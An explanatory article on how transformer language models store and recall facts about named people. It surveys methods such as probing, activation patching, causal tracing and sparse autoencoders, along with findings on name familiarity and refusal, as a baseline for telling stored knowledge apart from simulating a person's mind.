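# How Transformers Recall Facts About Named People, as a Baseline for Telling Stored Knowledge from a Model of a Mind

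## What it means for a language model to know facts about a person

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training on very large amounts of writing stores a great deal of information about particular people in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Given the words "The spouse of Barack Obama is", a capable model continues with "Michelle", even though those words don't contain the answer.

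When a language model produces true statements about someone, it could be retrieving a stored record, roughly as an encyclopedia holds a record of Obama's marriage. Or it could be running a model of the person, computing what Obama believes, wants or feels and deriving the statement from that. A stored record seems the obvious explanation when the language model names Obama's spouse. The explanation is less clear when the same network writes a speech in Obama's voice or predicts how he would react to news. The output alone doesn't show which process produced it, so researchers have to examine the internal computation.

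Whether a language model only stores facts about a person or also simulates that person's mind matters morally to people who worry that a sufficiently detailed simulated person could suffer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the term "mind crime" for cases where an AI's own thinking contains morally significant beings and harms them. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) would let digital actors play characters in pain, except where "method acting" creates internal character models that themselves suffer while the actor feels no discomfort. *Mindcrime*, an entry on the alignment wiki Arbital, points out that the harm arises if the model is a person at all, whether or not it is the same person as its subject. It adds that a model which treats parts of a mind abstractly might still compute the rest in enough detail to be a person. There is no settled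 test for how much detail is enough. Retrieving the name of a man's wife from a record does not require simulating his mind, so a claim that a network contains such a mind needs evidence of some internal process that plain recall lacks.

### A record and a model of a mind

*Stored person knowledge* means facts about a named person that a model learned in training and stores in its weights, rather than facts in the prompt. *Active modelling of a mind* means computation that represents and updates what a particular person believes, wants or feels as the text goes on.

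A network can store the fact that Obama is a Christian in the same way as it stores his wife's name, even though the first fact is about what he believes. The topic of a statement therefore doesn't distinguish stored knowledge from a model of a mind. A newly invented story can provide a better test. In one such story, Obama puts his glasses in a drawer and leaves the room, and an aide moves them to a desk. Because the story is new, the model cannot have learned in training where he will look for them. To predict this, it has to keep his belief about where the glasses are separate from their actual location, and change that belief if a later sentence has the aide tell him.

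A language model can get facts about a person from its weights or from the prompt. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives the example of a chatbot that writes a biography of the basketball player Michael Jordan from a short request. The request doesn't contain the biography's content, so the model must be retrieving it from the weights. Other prompts supply the facts by introducing characters with a trait each, such as "Alice is brave". *Slot Machines* (2026) examined how models keep track of the traits of several such characters. The experimenters could make the model report a conflict between an earlier character and the current one by adding a direction that stood for the earlier character's trait to the network's internal signals. Here the model holds and compares information about fictional people as it reads, and that information came from the prompt.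 This still falls well short of a model of Alice's mind, since "brave" could be attached to "Alice" in much the way that "red" is attached to "box".

Philosophers distinguish occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment, from dispositional beliefs, which a person holds even while thinking of something else. Beckmann suggests that a network's temporary activity corresponds to occurrent beliefs and its stored associations to dispositional ones, though he leaves a careful account for later. These would be the model's beliefs about Obama, not Obama's own beliefs. Retrieving a stored fact also makes it active, so finding that a network is currently representing something about a person is not yet evidence that it is modelling that person's mind.

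Most research on recall writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as (Barack Obama, spouse, Michelle Obama). In the thin sense used in these experiments, a model "knows" the fact if it produces the attribute when a prompt gives the subject and relation. Experiments often check only the first token of the attribute. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) accept "Wash" as the start of "Washington".

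### From the prompt to the answer

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that first cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary has about 50,000 entries in GPT-2 and GPT-J, the two models that Geva and colleagues studied. A rare name can break into several tokens; for example, "Pietro Mennea" becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". For simplicity, we treat each word of "The spouse of Barack Obama is" as one token. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (28 in GPT-J, 48 in the version of GPT-2 they studied).

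The running vector at one token position is called the *residual stream*. Each layer adds two things to it:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{(\ell)}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads, and $m_i^{(\ell)}$ is the output of its multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The equation leaves out some rescaling steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel that many components write to and later ones read from. Because the equation is a sum, a researcher can delete or replace one term and see what happens to the answer.

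*Attention heads* are the only components that move information between positions, and they move it only from earlier positions to later ones. At each position, a head computes a weighted average of the vectors at that position and the ones before it, then adds a transformed version of that average to the stream. The vector at "Obama" can therefore include information from "Barack", but not the other way around.

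The *MLP layer* works on each position separately:

$$m_i^{(\ell)} = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{in}}\,(h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)})\right)$$

$W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are tables of weights and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, describe a *neuron* in this layer as a pair of vectors. One detects a pattern in the stream, and the other is added back in proportion to how strongly the neuron responds. In an idealised case from Beckmann, the pattern is "Michael" together with "Jordan", and the neuron adds "plays basketball". In typical transformers, MLPs contain about twice as many weights as attention heads, so they are a natural first place to look for facts, though heads can store associations too.

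Much of the research concentrates on the *last subject token*, the final token of the person's name and the only position in the name that can draw on all of it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) found that activity there in the middle layers had a strong effect on the answer. Word order determines whether this position can also draw on the words that specify the fact. The position of "Obama" can take in the word "spouse" in "The spouse of Barack Obama is", but in "Barack Obama is married to" the words "married to" come after the name, so anything the network retrieves at "Obama" must be retrieved without information about which fact is needed.

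After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position, which is the token "is" in this example, into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Michelle" should have one of the highest probabilities.

### Tools for reading the internals

These tools require access to a model's weights or internal activity, so the evidence comes largely from models that anyone can download. The models used in recall research have mostly been small by 2026 standards. Meng and colleagues studied one with 1.5 billion weights. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) covers two with about 8 billion each.

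A network's activations are the numbers it computes on a given run, and the simplest way to read them is with a *probe*. To build one, a researcher might take the activation vectors at the last subject token for a thousand named people, label each person as a politician or not, and fit a simple classifier, such as one that takes a weighted sum of the entries of each vector $h$ with learned weights $w$ and checks whether $w \cdot h + b$ is above zero. If the classifier works on people it was not fitted to, the vectors contain information about who is a politician, though the network may never use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that probing has found many kinds of information in activations, but cautions that researchers must still consider what they can conclude from its presence. Probing is even weaker evidence that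 a network models a person's mind, because a probe for Obama's party would work equally well on a stored label and on a working model of his convictions.

*Activation patching* tests whether the network uses the information it holds. A researcher runs the model on "The spouse of Barack Obama is" and saves the vector at "Obama" after some layer. The researcher then runs the model on "The spouse of Donald Trump is", replaces the vector at "Trump" after the same layer with the saved one, and lets the rest of the computation continue. If the answer changes from "Melania" to "Michelle", the saved vector carried enough information to determine the answer.

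A successful patch does not show that the vector already contained Michelle's name, because a patch in the very first layers could also succeed by swapping one surname for another and leaving the later layers to retrieve the name. Hochman and colleagues get around this by copying the name's vector from one layer into all the layers above it, so that the model cannot process the name any further. At the earliest layer where the model still answers correctly, the name's vector needs no more processing. They also found that models often have an alternative set of layers that can retrieve the same fact. A component may therefore have retrieved the fact in the undisturbed run even if the model still answers correctly when a researcher disables that component.

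Patching can show that a vector matters without showing what the numbers in it mean. *From Approximation to Emergence* separates components, such as neurons and heads, which are places where computation happens, from *features*, which are hypotheses about the variables that the model uses. The usual assumption is that a feature such as "is a politician" corresponds to a direction in the space of possible vectors. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at exact right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly so. *Superposition* is the idea that networks exploit this to store more features than they have neurons or dimensions. Suppose a vector is a sum of features, $h = \sum_j z_j v_j$, where each direction $v_j$ has length one and $z_j$ is the strength of the feature. Reading off feature $k$ then gives

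$$v_k \cdot h = z_k + \sum_{j \neq k} z_j\,(v_j \cdot v_k)$$

The second term is interference from the other features, and it usually stays small when only a few are active at once. This condition plausibly holds for facts about people, since most texts mention very few of the people a model has information about.

If features do share directions in this way, researchers have to separate them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list, with nearly all the strengths $z_j$ at zero. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is active, and many of the labels make sense. But the second network produces the list, and the known problems that Barez and colleagues describe include duplicated features and features that change when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random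 start.

In the autumn of 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up too early on interpreting individual neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of one language model that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately, and thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for why neurons in an early image model looked so muddled. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from the same company, Goodfire, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised another model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, arguing that the residual stream probably uses something like superposition because it has to compress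 a lot into limited space, but that the interference would be too harmful in MLP neurons.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that it usually takes changes to many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. These neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so the fact was spread out but still readable. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Even so, a neuron that helps to output a name need not be about a person. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

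### The usual account of recall

The usual account is a hypothesis, and each of its steps can be tested. In this account, early attention heads combine the parts of the name by bringing "Barack" into the position of "Obama". Early and middle MLP layers then add Obama's attributes, including his spouse, to the vector at that position. Information about the relation, "spouse", reaches the final position, "is". Later attention heads use it to select the matching attribute at "Obama" and move it to the final position, where the model produces "Michelle".

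## Choosing people and questions, and ruling out guesses

To test this account, researchers first need questions that a model answers from stored facts. Asking about many people and keeping every question the model gets right isn't enough, because a model can answer correctly without having stored that fact about the person. It can complete "The mother tongue of Pierre Lefèvre is" with "French" because the name sounds French, or say that Barack Obama is a Christian because most American presidents have been Christians. Tracing "French" through the network would then show how the model handles French-sounding names, not where it stores facts about Lefèvre.

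Guessing also makes it harder to tell a stored record from a model of a mind. A language model can write a plausible sentence about someone's beliefs without using either, because the sentence would fit most people with that job or nationality. So evidence that a statement did not come from a stored fact is not enough to show that the network modelled the person's mind.

### Four ways to complete a sentence

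*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) divides completions into four types. The examples below come from the version of GPT-2 that Meng and colleagues studied.

| Type | Prompt and completion | What the model seems to do |
|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" | Continues the text without stating a fact |
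| Guesswork | "Joseph Clay was originally from" → "Ohio" (the right answer is Philadelphia) | Gives the right kind of answer, but changes it when the wording changes |
| Heuristics | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → "Japan" (the person is invented) | Gives a steady answer that follows from the name or the wording |
| Exact fact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" | Gives a steady, correct answer with no obvious shortcut |

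Three tests separate the types. A completion counts as a fact only if it is the right kind of thing, such as a place name after "was born in". It counts as confident if it is among the model's three likeliest predictions for at least five paraphrases of the question, and as guesswork if it appears for only one. The remaining test looks for shortcuts, using three filters:

- The name filter gives the model a prompt such as "Thomas Ong is a common name in the following country:". If the answer to the original question is among the top ten predictions, the name alone may have suggested it.
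- The prompt filter replaces the name with "he" or "she". If the answer still ranks in the top ten, the wording may have suggested it.
- The overlap filter catches answers that repeat part of the subject, as when Llama 2 7B names "Lim" as the country whose capital is the invented city of Limanaga.

For their exact-recall set, Saynova and colleagues kept only correct, confident answers that no filter flagged. They also required the subject to have a Wikipedia page-view score above 1,000 for 2019, as a rough sign that the training text mentioned it often. This left only 191 separate facts for GPT-2 and 601 for Llama 2 13B. The heuristics set used invented names, since a model cannot have memorised facts about people who don't exist.

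The same filters cast doubt on an influential dataset. Meng and colleagues used 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 completes correctly to draw conclusions about where the model stores facts. Saynova and colleagues found that the model might have completed 510 of these using heuristics, and that about 365 concern subjects so obscure that the model is unlikely to have memorised the fact. The two groups overlap, and about 478 prompts pass both checks. Eight prompts contain the word "not", including "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the", for which the dataset counts "French" as correct.

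The filters show only that GPT-2 could have guessed in those 510 cases, not that it did. A model may well store a Korean politician's nationality even though anyone could guess it from the name. The filters also miss some shortcuts. GPT-2 linked the invented names "Nina Schopenhauer" and "Roch Chagnon" with philosophy and anthropology, presumably because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon, and no filter caught either case.

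The distinction matters because the four types look different inside the network. Causal tracing damages the subject's name and then restores single activations to see which ones bring the answer back. For exact recall, this gave a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token, as the usual account predicts. Heuristic answers had no such peak at any position. For guesswork and generic text, the late layers at the final position mattered most. When Saynova and colleagues mixed exact recall, heuristics and guesswork in roughly equal parts, the middle-layer peak reappeared, although the heuristics and guesswork, about two thirds of the sample, did not show it when analysed separately.

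They also blocked the final position from attending to the name. This cut the probability of the answer by about 80% for exact recall and 40% for guesswork, but only 7% for generic text. Where the wording alone suggested the answer, blocking the name made the answer more likely.

These results support the usual account for facts that a model recalls rather than guesses, and show that an average over all correct answers can hide other processes. It is less clear how many distinct processes there are. The results also varied with how probable the model's prediction was, so some of the difference between recall and guessing may come from confidence.

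### Checks for a list of people

A researcher can ask for the fact (Barack Obama, spouse, Michelle Obama) in several ways, such as "The spouse of Barack Obama is", "Barack Obama is married to" and "Barack Obama's wife is". If the model answers "Michelle" to only one of them, it is probably a guess. The researcher can then try "He is married to", without the name. If "Michelle" still ranks high, the wording partly explains the answer. A spouse or an employer generally makes a better test than a nationality, a religion or a native language, because it is harder to guess from the name. Repeating the surname "Obama" should not count toward the score.

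Invented names test for subtler shortcuts. "The spouse of Leonard Obama is" would show whether the surname alone brings up "Michelle", much as "Schopenhauer" brought up philosophy. The invented names need to resemble the real ones in other respects, or a probe that seems to detect familiarity may only detect strange spelling or extra length. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, made up 240 Polish names of people and places, searched Polish Wikipedia to make sure none existed, and matched them to 1,200 real ones by number of tokens. Invented items can also stand in for obscure ones whose facts are hard to check. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models treat nonexistent concepts much like rare real ones.

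Misspelling a name is another way to check for guessing. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found that writing "Michael Joordan" for "Michael Jordan" activated a feature for unfamiliar names in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. A guess based on the sound of a name should survive a small misspelling, so if the answer disappears, it probably depended on recognising the person. Getting the same answer tells us little, because the model may have recognised the person despite the typo.

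Asking only one question about each person can mislead, because the model may guess the answer, or get it wrong despite having stored many other facts about the person. Ferrando and colleagues therefore asked about several attributes of each person, film, song or city. They labeled the subject known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that this mislabels some cases, since a model can guess two attributes correctly, or have stored only facts that the questions didn't cover.

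With an open question, researchers don't need to pick the right facts in advance. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models for facts about each of 4,685 people, tools and other named things. Many people share a name, so each question included the person's role, employer and field. A model could use these details to invent a fluent biography, so a second language model judged the answers and gave credit only for a specific, correct fact that did not follow from the details provided. Invented people scored at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every model recognised the name. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton scored 1.00. Gold medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 0.12 on average, so a prestigious award does not guarantee that models have stored anything about the person who won it.

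Page views are a quick way to find people a model is likely to know about, but a given model may know little about even the people the public looks up most. Brzezinka sorted the real Polish names into ten groups by page views and tested twelve models from four families. In Bielik-11B, a model built for Polish, the share of correct answers rose from 6% for the least viewed group to 68% for the most viewed. Qwen3-14B, a larger model with no special focus on Polish, reached only 16% for the most viewed group. A list of famous Poles would therefore suit a study of recall in Bielik but be nearly useless for one in Qwen.

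Scoring only the first token of an answer causes another problem, because different answers can start with the same token. When asked where the band Don Broco started, Llama 2 7B produced "Bed", which Saynova and colleagues counted as Bedford, although it could equally begin "Bedworth". "South" fits both South Korea and South Africa. First tokens are convenient for tracing because the experiment only has to follow one probability. A sensible compromise is to let the model write its full answer once, check it, and trace the first token only if no likely wrong answer starts with it.

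Asking the model whom it knows is a poor substitute for any of this. Li and Shi had models compare pairs of names and say which they recognised better. The resulting rankings had a correlation of about 0.6 with how widely the whole panel knew a name, but almost none with how much the model itself could say about the names it knew. The models almost never chose an invented name over one they knew, so they have some usable information about familiarity.

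### How a model registers that a name is familiar

Ferrando and colleagues looked for this information with sparse autoencoders. They recorded the features active at the last token of each name in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For every feature $j$ they calculated

$$s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

where $f_j^{\text{unknown}}$ is the share of unknown names on which the feature is active and $f_j^{\text{known}}$ is the share of known ones. A score of 1 would mean that the feature responds to every unknown name and no known one. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for a known-name feature.

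They wanted features that work for any kind of name, so they took each feature's lowest score across basketball players, films, songs and cities, and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. In the 2B model, which has 26 layers, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The best features did generalise: the unknown-name feature responded to both the invented player Wilson Brown and "20 Angry Men", an altered film title. Because the same features work for films and songs, they reflect something about the language model's own store of facts and cannot be part of a model of a person's mind.

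The separation may look sharper than it is because the study discarded everything the model could only partly recall. Brzezinka's probes, trained to tell real names from invented ones, gave more graded scores in some models. In the Polish-adapted families, the familiarity score among real names rose with page views, with average correlations between 0.28 and 0.57. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3 the correlation was at most 0.11, although their activations still separated real names from invented ones. Exposure in training explains at least part of the difference. One base model's correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28 after its developers trained it further on Polish text, and another's rose from 0.19 to 0.36.

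To find out whether a model uses these features, Ferrando and colleagues turned to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which sometimes declines to answer when it lacks information. They added the direction of the unknown-name feature, $v$, to the residual stream:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Adding the unknown-name feature brought refusals close to 100% on 100 questions about unknown names. It could also make the model refuse to answer about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name feature instead reduced refusals slightly and led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown. The added vector $\alpha v$ was about twice as long as the vector it was added to, so the model was in a state that ordinary text might never produce. A gentler test also supported the feature's role in refusals. When the researchers altered the weights so that no component could write in the unknown-name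 direction, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. The later attention heads that fetch attributes attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name feature at a known name weakened this attention, which makes the model less able to fetch a fact even if its weights contain it.

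### Refusing by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) described a related mechanism in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's MLP layers with an approximation that is easier to interpret, used it to form hypotheses about how features affect one another, and then tested those hypotheses on the original model.

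One of their test names was Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to Claude. Given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, Claude wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Claude apologised and replied that it could not find a record of him. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Gemma's top answer for Batkin was golf, with a probability of 12.1%, whereas basketball got 72.8% for Michael Jordan.

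According to Lindsey and colleagues, the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so Claude is inclined to refuse by default. An unfamiliar name, such as Batkin, leaves them active. "Michael Jordan" activates features for known entities and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features and allow Claude to answer "Basketball". Strengthening the known-answer features for Batkin made Claude name an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them for Jordan sometimes made it answer with words such as "Hypothetical".

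Strengthening the unknown-name features did not make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, and interventions generally had to be very large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the Batkin case is one of those successes.

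Brzezinka's 2026 research supports the causal role of familiarity. Of the twelve models tested, only Gemma-4-12B refused without intervention. In that model, adding a familiarity direction at a single layer raised the refusal rate from 24% to 100% for well-known names and lowered it from 73% to zero for unknown ones.

Only some models, however, seem to learn in training to refuse by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema to Qwen3-1.7B. The model answered 235 correctly, refused 147 and gave wrong answers to 402. It refused only questions about events after its training data ended, and its refusals nearly always began by mentioning that cutoff. Kazei concludes that this model tries to answer by default, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude refuses by default. Llama 3.2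 3B was closer to Claude, refusing 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly. A date seems to have triggered Qwen's refusals, so the experiment doesn't directly test how it treats unfamiliar names. Brzezinka's results offer some evidence on this. Qwen3-14B's activations distinguished real Polish names from invented ones, but the model still confidently made up answers.

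Kazei also tested what the refusal signal controls by pushing the vector in Qwen's last layers just before the model began to answer. With a strong push towards refusal, the model began its answers to all 30 questions it had previously got wrong with words such as "As of", but only 30% of those answers ended as real refusals, and the rest went on to state something. Making the model start with those words, without changing the vector, produced about the same share of refusals. With a push the other way, the model gave wrong answers to 77% of the questions it had previously refused. There was therefore little sign that the model knew the answers it had refused to give. The direction seems to control how the answer starts without supplying or removing the fact.

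The middle-layer familiarity signal and the late refusal signal are therefore probably different things. Brzezinka found evidence of this in one model, Gemma-4-12B. It refused to answer about a few well-known athletes, mostly ones with low familiarity scores. Among unknown and invented athletes, the familiarity score hardly predicted which questions the model would refuse, but the late layers did.

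In Llama 3.1 8B the gap between information and behaviour is even wider. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a probe could tell answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy, while the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. Kazei's caution that a question's wording often reveals its category applies to any such probe. A classifier that saw only the text of Kazei's questions could tell whether they concerned events after the cutoff about 95% of the time. Kazei therefore counts a probe as evidence about the model's internal state only if it beats text-only classifiers. The refusal probe did so by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B, but by an unconvincing 2.2 in Llama 3.2 3B.

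It is less clear whether an invented answer has an internal mark of its own. Kazei searched 32,768 features of Qwen3-1.7B and found none that generally signalled a wrong answer, although the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the vectors. *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) attributes false answers in Gemma 2 9B to a small set of features, mostly in later layers. The paper selected the 100 of 131,072 features that did most to favour the wrong token over the right one. These features may help catch errors, but something has to favour the wrong word whenever a model produces one, so the result is compatible with Kazei's view that the model makes its usual attempt at an answer and the fact is missing.

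### Recognising a name without having the fact

Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Claude recognized a name and answered a question about it, but lacked the fact it needed. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-answer and known-entity features that respond to Michael Jordan were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude refuse. With Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, those features stayed inactive and Claude said that it could not name a paper. It seems that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to turn off the refusal, and that Claude then guessed a paper that suited his field.

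Recognising a person is therefore separate from storing a particular fact about them, and an experiment has to check both. Each fact needs its own test, because a known-name feature can be active even when the model lacks that fact. Researchers also can't infer from a refusal that the fact is missing, since Ferrando and colleagues made Gemma refuse questions about players it knew.

Activation patching experiments also need to separate familiarity from stored facts. Suppose that copying the vector at "Jordan" into the prompt about Batkin makes a model stop refusing and answer "basketball". The vector carries both information about the sport and a signal that the name is familiar, and that signal can end a refusal and strengthen attention to the name. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Swapping the vectors of two people who are similarly familiar to the model, such as Obama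 and Trump, keeps familiarity roughly constant, so a change from "Melania" to "Michelle" is much better evidence that the vector determined which fact the model produced.

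## Locating a fact with causal tracing

After listing facts that a model recalls rather than guesses, researchers look for the parts of the network that produce each answer. They often use causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. The method involves damaging a name and restoring single activations.

### Three runs of one prompt

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) traces the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which a model should continue with "Seattle". The procedure is the same for a person's name.

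In the *clean run*, the model processes the prompt as usual, and the researcher saves the vector at every token position after every layer. In the *corrupted run*, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the name's tokens before they enter the first layer, so the model can no longer identify which landmark the prompt is about. In the *corrupted run with restoration*, the researcher adds the same noise but replaces the vector at one position $i$ and one layer $\ell$ with the one saved from the clean run. The model then computes everything after that point without further changes by the researcher.

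Let $P(o)$ be the probability of the right answer $o$ in the clean run, $P_*(o)$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,i,\ell}(o)$ its probability when the clean vector is back in place at position $i$ and layer $\ell$. Then

$$\text{total effect} = P(o) - P_*(o)$$

$$\text{indirect effect}(i,\ell) = P_{*,\,i,\ell}(o) - P_*(o)$$

The total effect is the probability that the noise destroys. The indirect effect is the part of it that one restored vector brings back.

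In the Space Needle example, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring one vector raises the probability to 0.600 (an invented figure), the vector's indirect effect is 0.600 − 0.001 = 0.599. Hase and colleagues also divide the indirect effect by the total effect, which here gives 0.599 / 0.922, or about 0.65. A result of 0 means the restoration left the probability unchanged, and 1 means it fully recovered the answer. Dividing allows comparison between a fact to which the model gives a probability near 1 and one to which it gives only 0.2.

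The researcher repeats the restoration for every position and layer. A ten-token prompt in a 48-layer model requires 480 restored runs, and Meng and colleagues repeated the process with ten samples of noise for each prompt. The result is a grid of scores showing where in the network a clean vector can recover the answer.

### The original result in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues averaged these grids over 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right token from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a drop they report as an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. These were the largest indirect effects:

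| What the researchers restored | Position | Centre of the effect | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One residual stream vector | Last subject token | Layer 15 | 8.7 points |
| Outputs of ten neighbouring MLP layers | Last subject token | Layer 17 | 6.6 points |
| Outputs of ten neighbouring attention layers | Last subject token | – | 1.6 points |
| Outputs of ten neighbouring attention layers | Last token of the prompt | Layer 32 | About 8 points |

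Causal tracing revealed an unexpectedly strong effect at the name. Restoring a single vector there, less than a third of the way up the network, reversed nearly half of the noise's effect. The MLP layers at that position mattered about four times as much as the attention layers. The effect was also strong at the end of the prompt, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from the last position.

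These scores, like any successful patching result, don't show whether the restored vector already contained the answer or only identified the subject for later layers. To separate these possibilities, Meng and colleagues again restored a clean vector at the last subject token, but fixed every MLP output at that position to its value from the corrupted run. The restored vector could still pass information on through attention, but it could no longer change the outputs of the MLP layers above it.

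When the MLP outputs were frozen, restored vectors in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such difference between low and high layers. This suggests that the vector at the name first identifies the subject, and that middle MLP layers then turn this into information the rest of the network can use to answer. This is better evidence for the MLP layers' role than the averages alone, but the frozen outputs were computed from a garbled name, so they may push the model towards wrong answers as well as remove information needed for the right one.

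### How the settings change the result

The result of a causal trace depends on how the researcher corrupts the name, how much of the network they restore at a time, and how they score the answer.

The noise has to be strong enough to stop the model from giving the right answer. Meng and colleagues used noise three times the typical spread of the model's token vectors. When they reduced it to the size of the spread, the total effect became very small, leaving little to restore. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that noise only slightly weaker than the original setting can let the model recover the right answer by itself.

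Instead of adding noise, a researcher can swap in another real name. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, collected 145 pairs of prompts matched in token count. One pair asks which sport Honus Wagner (baseball) and Don Shula (football) play. They patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL from one prompt of each pair into the other. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak hardly stood out when they swapped names. The noise peak was two to five times as high across the window sizes they tried.

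One likely reason is that a swap preserves everything the two people have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in "Angela Merkel is the leader of". Patching then finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that only encode that the answer should be a country. Noise removes the shared information too, probably including the familiarity signal, so part of a large noise peak could come from the model merely recognising a famous name.

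Noise also puts the network into states that did not occur in training. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in a different task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the right name, and on clean prompts they gave it an average attention weight of 0.58. After a swap, these heads worked normally and attended to the other name. After noise, they gave the two names weights of 0.26 and 0.21, so the noise had disrupted the copying mechanism as well as removing information.

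For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, Zhang and Nanda found that swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did, so noise does not always exaggerate. They recommend swaps where possible and keep noise for prompts that have no suitable partner. Prompts with a rare name that breaks into many tokens will often lack one.

The result also depends on how many layers are restored at once. Meng and colleagues restored ten MLP layers together because restoring the output of just one had almost no effect. Their MLP peak "at layer 17" therefore covers layers 13 to 22. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring three layers together had 1.40 times the summed effect of restoring each one alone. The ratio was 1.75 for five layers and 1.59 for ten. Neighbouring layers may do something together that none of them does alone, and a wide window also keeps corrupted information out of the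 layers it covers. Either way, the peak cannot identify a single layer as the place where a fact is stored.

The remaining choice is how to score the answer. A model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary and then converts the logits into probabilities. The same change in a logit can change the probability by very different amounts. If a component adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, a probability of 0.1% rises to about 0.7%, while a probability of 27% rises to about 73%. In a trace that uses probabilities, the component would seem nearly irrelevant in the first case and decisive in the second.

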